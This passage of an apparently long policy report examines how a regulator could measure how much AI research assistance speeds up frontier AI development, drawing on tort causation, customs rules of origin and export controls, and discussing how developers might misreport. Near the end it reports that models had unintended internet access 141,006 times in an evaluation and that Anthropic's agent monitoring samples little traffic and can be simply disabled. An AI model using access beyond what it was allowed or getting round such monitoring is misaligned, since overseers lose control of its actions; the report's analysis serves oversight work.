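However, the result would be the same if the human team had been one day behind instead of three months. The NESS test identifies who made a discovery but doesn't measure how much difference their involvement made, so a rule based on it would count all 3 points even if AI had saved only one day.

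The but-for test suits a gain threshold better than it suits arson. When people and AI find the same improvement on the same day, AI has added nothing to the company's capability, so the test's result of zero is correct. But if two AI agents find the same improvement, an inspector who removed them one at a time would find that neither made a difference and wrongly conclude that AI had contributed nothing. The rule should therefore compare the company with one that had no AI research assistance at all.

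### Substantial and contributing factors

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of US law called Restatements. Its first two Restatements of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, dealt with the two fires by asking whether each was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this test circular and vague, and argues that it gets the two fires right mainly because it lets judges follow their intuitions.

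The Third Restatement dropped the phrase "substantial factor" because courts had found it confusing and misused it. Some treated it as a weaker requirement than the but-for test, and others as an additional requirement. It went back to the but-for test and added a separate rule for cases with more than one sufficient cause.

Anthropic's phrase "substantially attributable" has the same weakness. An agent that makes a discovery alone is surely a substantial factor in it. But the phrase gives no way to decide whether the agent was a substantial factor if one researcher suggested looking at the data filter, the agent wrote the code and ran 40 experiments, and another researcher spotted the pattern in the results.

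In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar test in criminal law. Joshua Banka died after taking several drugs, including heroin he bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years when death "results from" a drug the defendant supplied. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough.

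The Supreme Court held that it wasn't, because "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation. People would say that a 1–0 win resulted from the team's only home run, but not that a 5–2 win resulted from an early one. The government had argued that very minor contributions should not count, but it couldn't specify how large a contribution had to be. The Court asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%. It added that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had meant that.

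Drafters of a gain threshold face the same choice of words. If a rule limits gains that "result from" AI, the regulator has to show that the company would not have made them without AI. If it limits gains to which AI "contributes", it covers nearly every improvement at a company where agents write most of the code, which makes it close to a ban.

The but-for test can still go wrong if the regulator applies it to the crossing of a line. Take two companies whose progress has at least doubled:

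| | Pace without AI | Pace with AI | Added by AI | Is AI a but-for cause of the doubling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1.9 times the baseline | 2 times | 0.1 | Yes |
| Company B | 2.2 times the baseline | 3 times | 0.8 | No |

Under the but-for test, Company A crosses the threshold because it would not have doubled its pace without AI. Company B would have doubled its pace anyway, so it falls outside the threshold even though AI added eight times as much there. The regulator should apply the test to the size of the gain rather than to whether the pace doubled.

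Requiring but-for causation may not make a rule much narrower in practice. *When Cause-in-Fact Is, in Fact, Not the Solution* (Weinstein, 2019) argues that *Burrage* failed to narrow the reach of the sentencing rule. The Supreme Court pointed to convictions in which an expert had testified that one drug among several was a but-for cause. A regulator might also find an expert willing to testify that an AI company's researchers would have taken another year to find a given result without AI assistance.

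### When nobody can tell which cause was responsible

Sometimes the evidence needed to identify the cause has been lost or never existed. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered claims by women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. Many companies had made DES, and the daughters could not find out whose product had harmed them. The court allowed them to sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each manufacturer would pay in proportion to its own share unless it could prove it had not made the drug that the plaintiff's mother took.

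Suppose a company has no record of who found each of its 20 improvements last year, but agents ran 60% of its experiments. A regulator following *Sindell*, which divided liability among makers of the drug DES by market share, would attribute 60% of the gain to AI. That method was reasonable for DES because the manufacturers sold essentially the same drug, but experiments are not interchangeable, and one good one can be worth more than a thousand others. The 60% would also estimate how much of the gain AI found, not how much the company would have lacked without it.

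In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered claims over mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, in workers whom more than one employer had wrongly exposed to asbestos. Medical science could not establish whose asbestos had caused the disease, but the court allowed the workers to recover damages for the whole loss from any employer that had materially increased their risk. *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006) limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months. The UK Supreme Court later described *Fairchild* as a special rule for a disease with unusual features, so proof of increased risk cannot generally replace proof of causation.

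For AI research, the equivalent would be to ask how much AI raised the chance of finding the improvement by March. Suppose the chance was 20% without AI and 70% with it, and that AI never stops people from finding something they would otherwise have found. If the company does have the improvement by March, the probability that AI made the difference is

$$\frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}} = \frac{0.7 - 0.2}{0.7} = 71\%$$

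If people alone would have had a 50% chance, the figure drops to 29%. It exceeds one half only when AI more than doubles the chance.

For a single improvement, a civil court would normally count AI as the cause if the probability that AI caused it were 71%, but not if it were 29%. Over many improvements, this all-or-nothing approach produces large errors. The table shows how many points a regulator would attribute to AI if the company had found ten such improvements, each worth 1 point.

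| Probability that AI made the difference to each | More likely than not | Any material increase in the chance | In proportion to the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 29% | 0 | 10 | 2.9 |

The proportionate method is the best of these for a gain threshold, because the threshold applies to the total gain, and errors on individual improvements tend to cancel out when added together. It still depends on an estimate of what people would have found without AI help.

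### How sure a regulator must be

A standard of proof sets how confident a decision-maker must be. The usual standard in civil cases is the balance of probabilities, or more likely than not. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard with no agreed percentage. Under Anthropic's policy, it need only be "plausible" that automation caused much of a doubling, and a claim could meet that standard even if it was probably false.

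The standard of proof is separate from the size of AI's share. METR's guess of about 80% is an estimate of how much of Anthropic's current acceleration AI accounts for, not of how confident METR is in a claim. A court would need a definite claim to test, such as "AI caused at least half of the acceleration".

METR's public evidence easily makes that claim plausible. It might also satisfy the balance of probabilities, since METR's best guess is that AI's share is more than half, but the result would depend on how that share is defined. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. Counting the effect of those chips separately brings AI's share below 50%.

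Under the but-for test, however, the chips don't necessarily reduce AI's share. If Anthropic bought them only because AI had made its researchers faster, it would not have had them without AI, so their effect is part of AI's effect. A lawyer would treat this as a question of proximate cause, which concerns how far responsibility should extend along a chain of consequences. Whoever sets a gain threshold has to decide this in advance, or the same facts will support opposite conclusions about whether the threshold was crossed.

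The public evidence cannot meet the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, since METR itself would not be surprised if Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold.

A rule with several conditions could also let a regulator win a case when the conditions are probably not all met, because civil courts generally consider each element separately. Suppose it is 60% likely that progress has doubled and 60% likely that AI caused at least half of the acceleration, and that the two are independent. Each condition is more likely than not to be true, but the probability that both are true is only 36%. A rule can avoid this problem by having a single condition, such as that the gain attributable to AI exceeds 5 points.

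The standard of proof for a ban would depend on its penalties. Prison sentences and criminal fines would require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and in *Burrage* this applied to causation as well as to the sale of the drug. Civil fines would normally require proof on the balance of probabilities. "Plausible" would be enough for a temporary pause or an outside review. A gain threshold enforced through criminal penalties would therefore hardly ever lead to a conviction, unless companies' internal evidence is much clearer than what METR could publish.

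*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a forum post about bans on highly capable AI, recommends strict liability, which needs no proof of intent, for reaching precisely defined danger points before any harm occurs. The model is nuclear agreements, which use amounts such as 8 kg of plutonium. This approach suggests a way around the problem, though the post doesn't apply any causation test to AI research. It also warns that companies may treat civil fines as a cost of doing business.

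In AI research, such an offence might be letting agents change training code without a person's approval. A prosecutor could prove that from what happened, without having to show what people would have discovered by June. But the rule would apply whether the change improved the model by 10 points or not at all, so it would no longer be a gain threshold.

### Putting the burden on the developer

Regulators could also presume that AI caused any progress above the baseline rate unless the developer proves otherwise. The developer has the records and the staff, and the presumption would give it a reason to keep good evidence.

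*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* similarly shifted the burden of proof to the manufacturers. Richardson dissented on the ground that this guaranteed victory for the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs could not prove causation and the manufacturers could not disprove it, so whichever side had the burden would lose.

The objection is only partly right for AI companies. A developer can document its compute, hiring and data purchases. It can also measure how much the new filter helped by retraining a small model without it. But it can't document that its researchers would have found the filter in June, so in the running example it could prove the 3 points but not the three months.

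A fair presumption would therefore let the developer subtract what it can document. If its pace has doubled, and it shows that new chips alone would have raised the pace to 1.3 times the baseline, the regulator would treat AI as having made progress 2 / 1.3 = 1.54 times as fast. This would overstate AI's effect whenever people had made discoveries that nobody could credit to them. That may be acceptable for a pause of a few weeks, but it is harder to justify for a large fine. Prosecutors in a US criminal trial could not use the presumption, because they have to prove every element of the offence.

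## Tracing AI contributions as customs rules trace goods

Customs officers, like courts, often have to attribute a result to one of several contributors. A car assembled in Mexico may have a Japanese gearbox, a Canadian frame and American seats, and the duty on it depends on which country it is deemed to come from. Officers decide this from invoices and production records, and don't have to estimate what the factory would have built without the gearbox. AI developers keep such records too, so a gain threshold could use the same methods, treating AI as the foreign country.

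### How customs law assigns an origin

Rules of origin are the criteria governments use to determine a product's national source. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *Rules of Origin* (2016), governments all recognise substantial transformation but test for it differently. Some look for a change of tariff classification, others for a minimum percentage of value, and others for a particular manufacturing step. The *Agreement on Rules of Origin*, which binds members of the World Trade Organization, sets out the general principle that a product made in several countries comes from the one where the last substantial transformation took place.

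US officials ask whether the work substantially transformed the product, meaning that it produced a new article with a different name, character or use. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server* (2025) applies this test to a program for moving office files. Teams in China did 80% of the source-code programming, measured in hours, and about a third of all the development work. But a US team compiled the code, converting it from a form people can read into one a computer can run. The agency held that compiling was the last substantial transformation, and that the transformation therefore took place in the United States. It reached the same conclusion in *Country of Origin of Unifyia Platform Software* (2025), although a team in India had written 80% of that program's source code and a US-based platform compiled it automatically.

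In AI development, the obvious transformation is the training run, which turns code and data into a model. If the last transformation determined a model's origin, a developer could comply by having people carry out the final run, because the model would then count as human-made even if agents had written all the code and found every improvement in it.

The tariff-classification test is more mechanical. Every traded good has a code in an international list, and a product qualifies if its code differs enough from those of its imported materials. The result therefore depends heavily on how the list groups goods. Under the rules in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, grinding imported peppercorns in Canada can make the pepper a North American product, because whole and ground pepper have different subheadings and the rule requires only a change of subheading.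 Roasting imported coffee beans does not make the coffee North American, because the rule for coffee requires a change from another chapter, and raw and roasted coffee are in the same chapter.

AI research has no such list. If drafters wrote one with separate entries for data sets, training recipes and trained models, an inspector could apply it without estimating anything. But whether AI had "made" a model would depend on how finely the drafters had divided the work.

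### Percentages for cars and exports

A value test resembles a gain threshold more closely because it produces a number. The basic formula is

$$\text{regional value content} = \frac{\text{value of the good} - \text{value of non-originating materials}}{\text{value of the good}} \times 100$$

Non-originating materials are those from outside the region. A $30,000 car that contains $6,000 of non-originating materials has a regional value content of 80%. Materials of unknown origin count as non-originating, so a producer with poor records gets a lower percentage.

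The CUSMA is better known by its American name, USMCA. The US Trade Representative's *Report to Congress on the Operation of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) describes the rules a car must meet to trade within the region on the agreement's preferential terms. Its regional value content must be at least 75%, up from 62.5% under the previous agreement, NAFTA. Core parts such as the engine and gearbox must also qualify as North American, and 70% of the steel and aluminium the producer buys must come from the region. A minimum share of the production must come from workers who earn $16 an hour on average. According to the *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Rules of Origin* (2026), a guide from the trade-compliance association ICPA, these rules were still in force on 18 October 2026, although the United States had declined in July to extend the agreement.

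Two other rules make the percentages easier to meet. Cumulation lets a producer treat the three countries as one, so a Canadian part counts as originating when a Mexican factory uses it. Under the USMCA's de minimis allowance, a good is generally exempt from the value test if non-originating materials make up no more than 10% of its value.

US export controls also use de minimis percentages, but to decide whether American law applies to a foreign-made product. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* currently exempts such a product, generally, if controlled American content is 25% or less of its value. The limit is 10% for countries under US embargo or designated as sponsors of terrorism. The same percentages apply to foreign technology "commingled with or drawn from" American technology, but the company must first file a report explaining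 its calculation.

For some items, the bureau allows no de minimis amount. Certain American jet-engine technology remains controlled even if a foreign company has only "consulted" it. The bureau can also control the "direct product" of specified American technology, even if that product contains no American parts. Regulators use these stricter rules where a small or invisible contribution could matter greatly, as is usual in AI research. But a direct-product rule for AI would cover any model whose developers used AI-written training code. That now includes almost every frontier model, so the rule would amount to a ban.

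### A $1,000 million project

Consider an invented project to develop a new model. The developer spends $700 million on compute for training and experiments, $200 million on staff, and $100 million on running AI agents. If AI takes the place of non-originating materials, the human value content is

$$\frac{1{,}000 - 100}{1{,}000} \times 100 = 90\%$$

AI's share is therefore 10%. Suppose the new model scores 12 points higher than the last one on a capability index, but would have scored only 6 points higher without the agents. The removal test attributes 6 points of the gain to AI, while the cost formula attributes 1.2. If the limit is 3 points, the developer breaks the rule under the removal test but complies under the cost formula. A 10% de minimis allowance would exempt the project.

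The share also changes when AI's contribution does not:

| Version of the project | Cost of AI use | Total cost | AI's share by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $100 million | $1,000 million | 10% |
| The price of running the same agents halves | $50 million | $950 million | 5.3% |
| The developer values its agents at the price customers pay, four times the cost | $400 million | $1,300 million | 30.8% |

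In all three versions, the agents do the same work and the model gains the same 12 points. The last row matters because frontier developers mostly use their own models, so no outside seller sets a price. Car makers have a similar problem with parts they sell to their own subsidiaries. The USMCA therefore has two versions of the formula, one based on the price of the good and one on the producer's net cost, and a producer may switch to net cost if officials reject its prices. A rule for AI should use cost from the start, and would have to specify whether that cost includes a share of the cost of training the agents.

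The formula can also overstate AI's effect because it measures spending. A developer that spent $400 million on agents whose experiments all failed would have an AI share of 31% but no gain from AI. The capital share, which covers all research compute, also measures spending.

Drafters would also have to reverse some details of customs law. The USMCA treats factory tools and other items that don't become part of the product as originating, wherever they were made. Under that rule, AI agents would not count as an AI contribution. The agreement also treats crops grown in the region as originating even if the seed was imported. The seed may cost very little, but without it there would be no crop. An AI-generated idea may likewise take few resources to produce yet be essential to a much better training method.

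These features make sense for trade because governments want to influence where companies spend money. The US Trade Representative's report credits the car rules with encouraging investment, and cites an estimate that companies have announced more than $346 billion in US investment since late 2018. Measuring spending is reasonable when the aim is to move it, but a gain threshold is meant to limit an effect, and cost is a poor guide to how large an effect is.

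A value-content rule could still be useful as a limit on inputs, for example by capping agents' share of a project's cost at 20%. An auditor could check invoices, payroll and computing records, and two auditors would probably get similar answers once the rule had fixed the accounting method. The limit would restrict how much AI a developer uses, but not how much faster its models improve.

### How AI content disappears from the accounts

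Even a simple percentage can lead to long disputes about what to count. Under a practice called roll-up, a part that has met its own threshold counts as 100% regional when officials assess the whole car. A $30,000 car might have core parts worth $15,000 that contain $3,000 of foreign material. Those parts are 80% regional, so they qualify. The rest of the car contains another $6,000 of foreign material. The car passes at 80% with roll-up, because only that $6,000 counts as foreign, but fails at 70% without it, because the full $9,000 counts.

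The United States argued that core parts which had qualified under a special averaging method could not be rolled up in this way. Mexico and Canada disagreed, and a panel ruled in their favour in January 2023. The panel noted that American negotiators had taken the same view as Mexico and Canada while drafting the agreement, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Retaliation Possible After U.S. Loses USMCA Case on Auto Rules*. The USTR reports that the ruling could mean 10 to 20% less North American content in each vehicle. The three governments had not settled the matter by July 2026.

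Roll-up would be a bigger problem in AI development, where each project builds on the last. If a rule lets AI supply up to 25% of the value at each stage, a company's data set that is 25% AI work qualifies and so counts as entirely human. The company then builds a training method in which the data set accounts for 75% of the value and new AI work for 25%. Officially the method is 25% AI, but the true figure is 25% + (75% × 25%) = 44%. After another similar stage it is 58%, though the company has never exceeded the limit. A rule for AI should therefore add up the AI content of every stage instead of resetting it to zero.

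That is feasible inside one company with good records. It gets much harder when the work leaves the company.

### A gain that Google could trace

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how far an AI contribution can be traced. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions are changed further. The paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in training a neural network. This made an important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

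Google could trace this gain because a known agent had made one identifiable change, and engineers could time the code with and without it. The gain was small, equal to about three days of progress if a 1% cut in time means a 1% cut in compute and efficiency normally triples each year. But Google said the agent had done in days what would have taken expert engineers months. Even in this unusually clear case, the 1% measures the size of the gain but not how much sooner the agent found it than people would have.

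AlphaEvolve also produced results that anyone can use, including a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. Google DeepMind published the result, and the same month programmers outside the company released OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. The matrix result may never speed up a training run, but an AI-found improvement that did could spread just as easily, and a developer that adopted it from a paper would have no invoice to show an inspector where it came from.

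### Papers, code, models and people

Customs rules work partly because a part such as a gearbox can be in only one car, whereas an idea can be used in every AI model at once. Copying an idea also costs almost nothing, so under a formula based on value, its contribution would count as zero.

The most obvious place to trace AI contributions is in papers. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched about 1.1 million papers and preprints for words that language models overuse. It estimated that AI had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers by September 2024. This figure is now old, and it measures AI's part in the wording rather than the ideas. A researcher may use AI to polish a report of a purely human discovery, or may personally write every sentence of a paper about an experiment that an AI agent designed.

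Figures for code have the same limitation, because they count lines without measuring how much each one matters. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a 2026 statement from Google's parent company that AI generates 50% of new code at Google, and the share at Anthropic is higher. Some of this code ends up in open-source libraries that other developers install.

Open models spread improvements further because other developers can learn what worked from their published designs, train on their outputs, or continue training the models themselves. Even a developer that avoids other companies' models will collect some AI-written text if it gathers training data from the internet.

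Finally, a researcher who changes jobs will remember what they learned from an agent's experiments, such as that a certain way of mixing data works well. A confidentiality agreement may stop them from taking code or documents, but it can hardly remove their better instincts about which experiments to run. They may not even know which of their habits began as an agent's suggestion.

### Progress that nobody made alone

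A laboratory that uses no AI can still benefit from improvements that AI made elsewhere. Suppose ten developers each have agents that find improvements worth 1 index point a year. If the improvements don't overlap, and 60% of their value reaches each of the other developers within the year, then each developer gains 1 point from its own agents and 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 points from everyone else's, for a total of 6.4.

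A regulator measuring what one developer would have lost by giving up AI would find a loss of only 1 point, because that developer would still have inherited the other 5.4. Under a limit of 3 points, all ten developers comply. But if none of them had used AI, each would have lost 6.4 points, more than twice the limit. Real discoveries overlap, which would make the total smaller, and companies keep many of their best methods secret, but the rule would still miss the gains from whatever they share.

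The same loophole affects the halfway rule, which would bar only the leading company from using its best model for frontier work. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who proposed the rule, argued in the thread Willison quoted that the frontier would by definition stop advancing. But if others used the model and published their findings, the leader could adopt their improvements without breaking the rule, and the frontier would advance again.

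### Measuring the whole industry

One remedy is to treat all developers as a single region, as cumulation does with Canada, Mexico and the United States. The regulator then does not need to know which company an improvement came from or how it reached the others. It compares the industry's progress with what it would have been if no developer had used AI. In the example, it finds the full 6.4 points.

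To collect some of the data, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies give governments confidential figures, such as how they distribute their compute. Governments could then publish only industry-wide totals. Companies might accept this more readily than publishing their own figures. The WTO agreement similarly requires customs authorities to keep confidential business information secret.

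However, an industry-wide measurement does not show which developers have to act. In the example, one developer that gave up AI would reduce its own gain by 1 point and everyone else's by 0.6, to 5.8. Six of the ten would have to give up AI before all of them were below 3. A regulator could choose the six by lottery, auction permits or cut everybody's use of agents, but each of these would limit AI use across the industry regardless of any individual developer's gain. Developers outside the regulator's jurisdiction would also keep contributing to the common stock.

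Another drawback of pooling, as the car rules show, is that a regional total can't reveal shifts between countries. By industry estimates, American parts made up more than 60% of the parts content of cars built in Mexico in 2017, but American content was only about 35% in 2024, even though the regional requirement had become stricter. The ICPA reports that the United States now wants a separate minimum of 50% American content, though it had found no published government text to confirm this. Similarly, an industry-wide total for AI could stay level while one company's AI-driven gains grew and the others' shrank.

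### Cut-off dates and disclosure

A regulator could instead treat everything published before a certain date as common property that needs no tracing. This would spare developers investigating the history of every old library. But a fixed date becomes less useful each year, as more of the methods in use were published after it.

NAFTA's drafters made a comparable mistake. They listed the car parts whose origin producers had to trace, and treated every other part as North American. The list dated from the early 1990s. As carmakers used more parts that hadn't existed then, more foreign components automatically counted as North American, and the USMCA abolished the rule.

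A moving date, such as one year before the start of each project, would avoid this problem but create a loophole. An AI-found improvement would stop counting as AI's work after a year, so a developer could wait until then to start a project that uses it. The common stock would also accumulate AI-made gains, as recent baselines already have.

The drafters would also need a default for work of unknown origin. If they copied the USMCA and counted it against the developer, most recent open-source code would probably count as AI work, since few projects record who or what wrote each line. If they copied NAFTA and counted it in the developer's favour, developers would have no reason to keep records.

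Disclosure rules would address the missing records by requiring authors and programmers to state what AI had contributed, and anyone who reused the work to pass that statement on. The paperwork could be manageable. For the wage part of the car rules, the US Department of Labor estimates that 9,343 respondents will spend about 220,000 hours on records, or roughly 24 hours each. But those respondents already have payroll records, whereas a research group would have to create most of its records.

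The labels would have to distinguish between polishing the text, writing the code, running the experiments and proposing the idea, because a single "AI-assisted" label would soon apply to nearly everything. Inside a company, a log of who proposed and tested each improvement in the final training run would be valuable evidence for any attribution method. Across the industry, the labels would get lost whenever somebody rewrote the code or reused the idea from memory.

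US export officials have largely stopped trying to trace knowledge that far. The BIS rules exempt published information and the results of fundamental research, even though a foreign company can use both. If a gain threshold had the same exemption, a developer could freely use AI-found improvements as soon as somebody published them. Without the exemption, a university group would have to find out how much AI had contributed to every paper it relied on.

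## Misreporting and how it could be checked

Every method of attribution relies on information that only the developer has, and the developer has a stake in the result. Suppose a rule forbids AI research assistance from speeding up progress by more than a factor of 1.5, and a developer's pace has doubled. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed for Anthropic, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI sped up progress by a factor of 2 / 1.2 = 1.67, which breaks the rule. If AI caused 60%, the pace without AI would be 1.4 times the old one and the factor would be 2 / 1.4 = 1.43, which complies.

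METR's 80% figure was uncertain enough that a developer in the same position could report 60%, and no outsider could prove it wrong. The developer would need to reassign only a quarter of AI's credit to new chips, better data or good hiring.

The incentive reverses when a developer is raising money. Any rival can buy chips, so investors may pay more for a company whose models help to build their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's typical engineer merges eight times as much code each day as before, largely because of Claude. Zinner notes that Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its use of AI "has already been accelerating our research and development".

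A regulator should compare what a developer tells investors with what it tells the regulator, since the developer has reason to overstate the speedup from AI to investors and understate it to the regulator. But this would expose only crude contradictions, because a company can truthfully tell investors that its engineers merge eight times as much code and tell a regulator that its models are improving only 1.4 times as fast.

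### Ways to shrink AI's share

The simplest way to misreport AI research assistance is to call it something else. Researchers have long used automated searches to find good training settings, so a developer could record an agent that proposes and tests settings as another search tool. Some experts would not consider this dishonest. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, notes that some observers regard the use of AI in research as a "mundane extension of existing software tools". A developer could also set up a subsidiary whose agents write training examples, then buy those examples and record the cost as spending on data. A rule can limit such relabelling by requiring developers to report which model did the work, whatever they call the tool.

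A developer could understate how much its methods improved by inflating the training compute it reports. Suppose its effective compute rises 81-fold in a year. If it used three times as much training compute as the year before, its methods improved 27-fold. If it reports nine times as much, they seem to have improved only ninefold. The developer could reach the higher figure by training for longer than was useful or, at less expense, by counting failed runs and experiments as part of the final run. Neither trick works if an inspector compares the old and new methods at last year's scale, because that test doesn't use the developer's reported total.

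A developer that really does buy far more chips is harder to deal with. Its accounts contain nothing false, and because chips and agents make each other more useful, the developer can argue that the chips caused most of the capability gain.

How large a gain looks also depends on the benchmark. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's internal capability index, or about a month of progress. On CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose problems that Anthropic has already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and the earlier Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%, so Model 2 closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and that score. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work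 and didn't give it many general skills. Anthropic disclosed both results, but another developer could truthfully publish only the index result and omit the CoBench result, which matters more for research.

Developers have just as much freedom in how they analyse the scores. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa explains that the range came from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A developer that could also choose its own baseline would have even more freedom, so the rule should fix all of these choices in advance.

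A developer can also keep its strongest model internal. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) reported that Anthropic revealed Model 2 in August 2026 and planned to use it only inside the company. Anthropic may have had good reasons, such as the danger of releasing it. But if a rule counted only released models, a less open developer could use such a model for research while its official pace of progress stayed normal. METR dated Anthropic's unreleased models from the day most employees could use them. A rule could do the same, though a developer might respond by giving the model to only a small team.

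As long as thresholds are voluntary, a developer can reword them. Mowshowitz expects that any frontier company would reword its threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Crossing Anthropic's threshold leads to safeguards and reports rather than a halt, so the company has had less reason to distort its results than it would under a ban. METR's reviews therefore give some idea of how much a result can vary because of honest uncertainty alone.

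In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so employees would have to give the same answer whether they thought the chance was 1% or 45%.

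Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

The number of doubters thus fell from five to none. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. However, Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the process could correct only overestimates of risk. The survey also referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged staff towards lower answers.

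METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use supported that conclusion. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

METR's November review covered the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

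METR called it plausible that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold, but Zinner points out that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, and METR could compare the two versions only because Anthropic had shared the private one, so this is not evidence of deception. But someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" might have imagined 1.3 as easily as 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any estimate of this kind, yet under a binding rule it could decide whether a project was legal. A developer could stay below the threshold without lying, just by choosing the lower of two defensible estimates. A rule should therefore make developers report their central estimate and its range, as well as whether they think they have reached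 the threshold.

### Lessons from tax and car emissions

Multinational companies face a similar temptation when deciding where to report profits. Suppose a company earns $100 million from a drug, but a subsidiary in a tax haven owns the patent. If the company pays the subsidiary an $80 million royalty, only $20 million remains taxable at home. Tax law generally asks what an unrelated firm would have charged, but a unique patent has no market price for comparison, just as no one can observe what would have happened if AI had not found a training method. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* observes that multinationals can use audited books to prove that such arrangements are legal, even when they defeat the purpose of the law.

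In 2021, more than 130 countries backed a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals, which makes it less profitable to move income to a tax haven. A threshold on gains from AI research assistance should similarly be paired with a limit that applies no matter how much of the gain the developer credits to AI, such as a cap on the developer's total pace of progress.

Volkswagen cheated on the measurement itself by fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have revealed the discrepancy. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

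An inspector should choose a model that the company's researchers are using that week and test it with their usual tools and compute, rather than accept a version the developer has prepared. At Anthropic, METR worked from records and interviews instead. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't rerun the benchmarks to check the scores.

### What each check would catch

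Usage logs are the best protection against relabelling. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave fuller records than people do, including their written reasoning, and that a company can monitor agents continuously in a way human staff would not accept. If a log shows that an agent proposed a new data filter in March, the developer can't easily credit it to a new employee in December. Compute logs would expose a padded training run, or heavy use of a model that the developer hadn't declared. Staff should record who proposed each idea before anyone knows whether it works. The developer should give an outsider a digital fingerprint of each day's log, so that any later change could be detected.

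A log can't show what people would have found without the agent, and it misses ideas that researchers get from an agent and later propose as their own. Somebody also has to read the log. Anthropic already monitors its agents for dangerous behaviour, but it samples only 0.2% of some internal traffic and acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. Mowshowitz adds that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation before Anthropic noticed this in a retrospective review.

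Auditors inside the company can catch a misleading summary, as METR did with the figure of 1.97, but much depends on the terms they work under. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. It had the same right over METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic let METR publish both without redactions. For the November assessment, METR mentions only that Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

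Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and an auditor in a voluntary arrangement can't force a company to hand over records. Under a binding rule, the regulator should choose the auditor, because developers would otherwise invite auditors they expect to be lenient. Even a well-chosen auditor with full access can't remove honest uncertainty, as METR's figure for AI's share was still a guess after it had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic.

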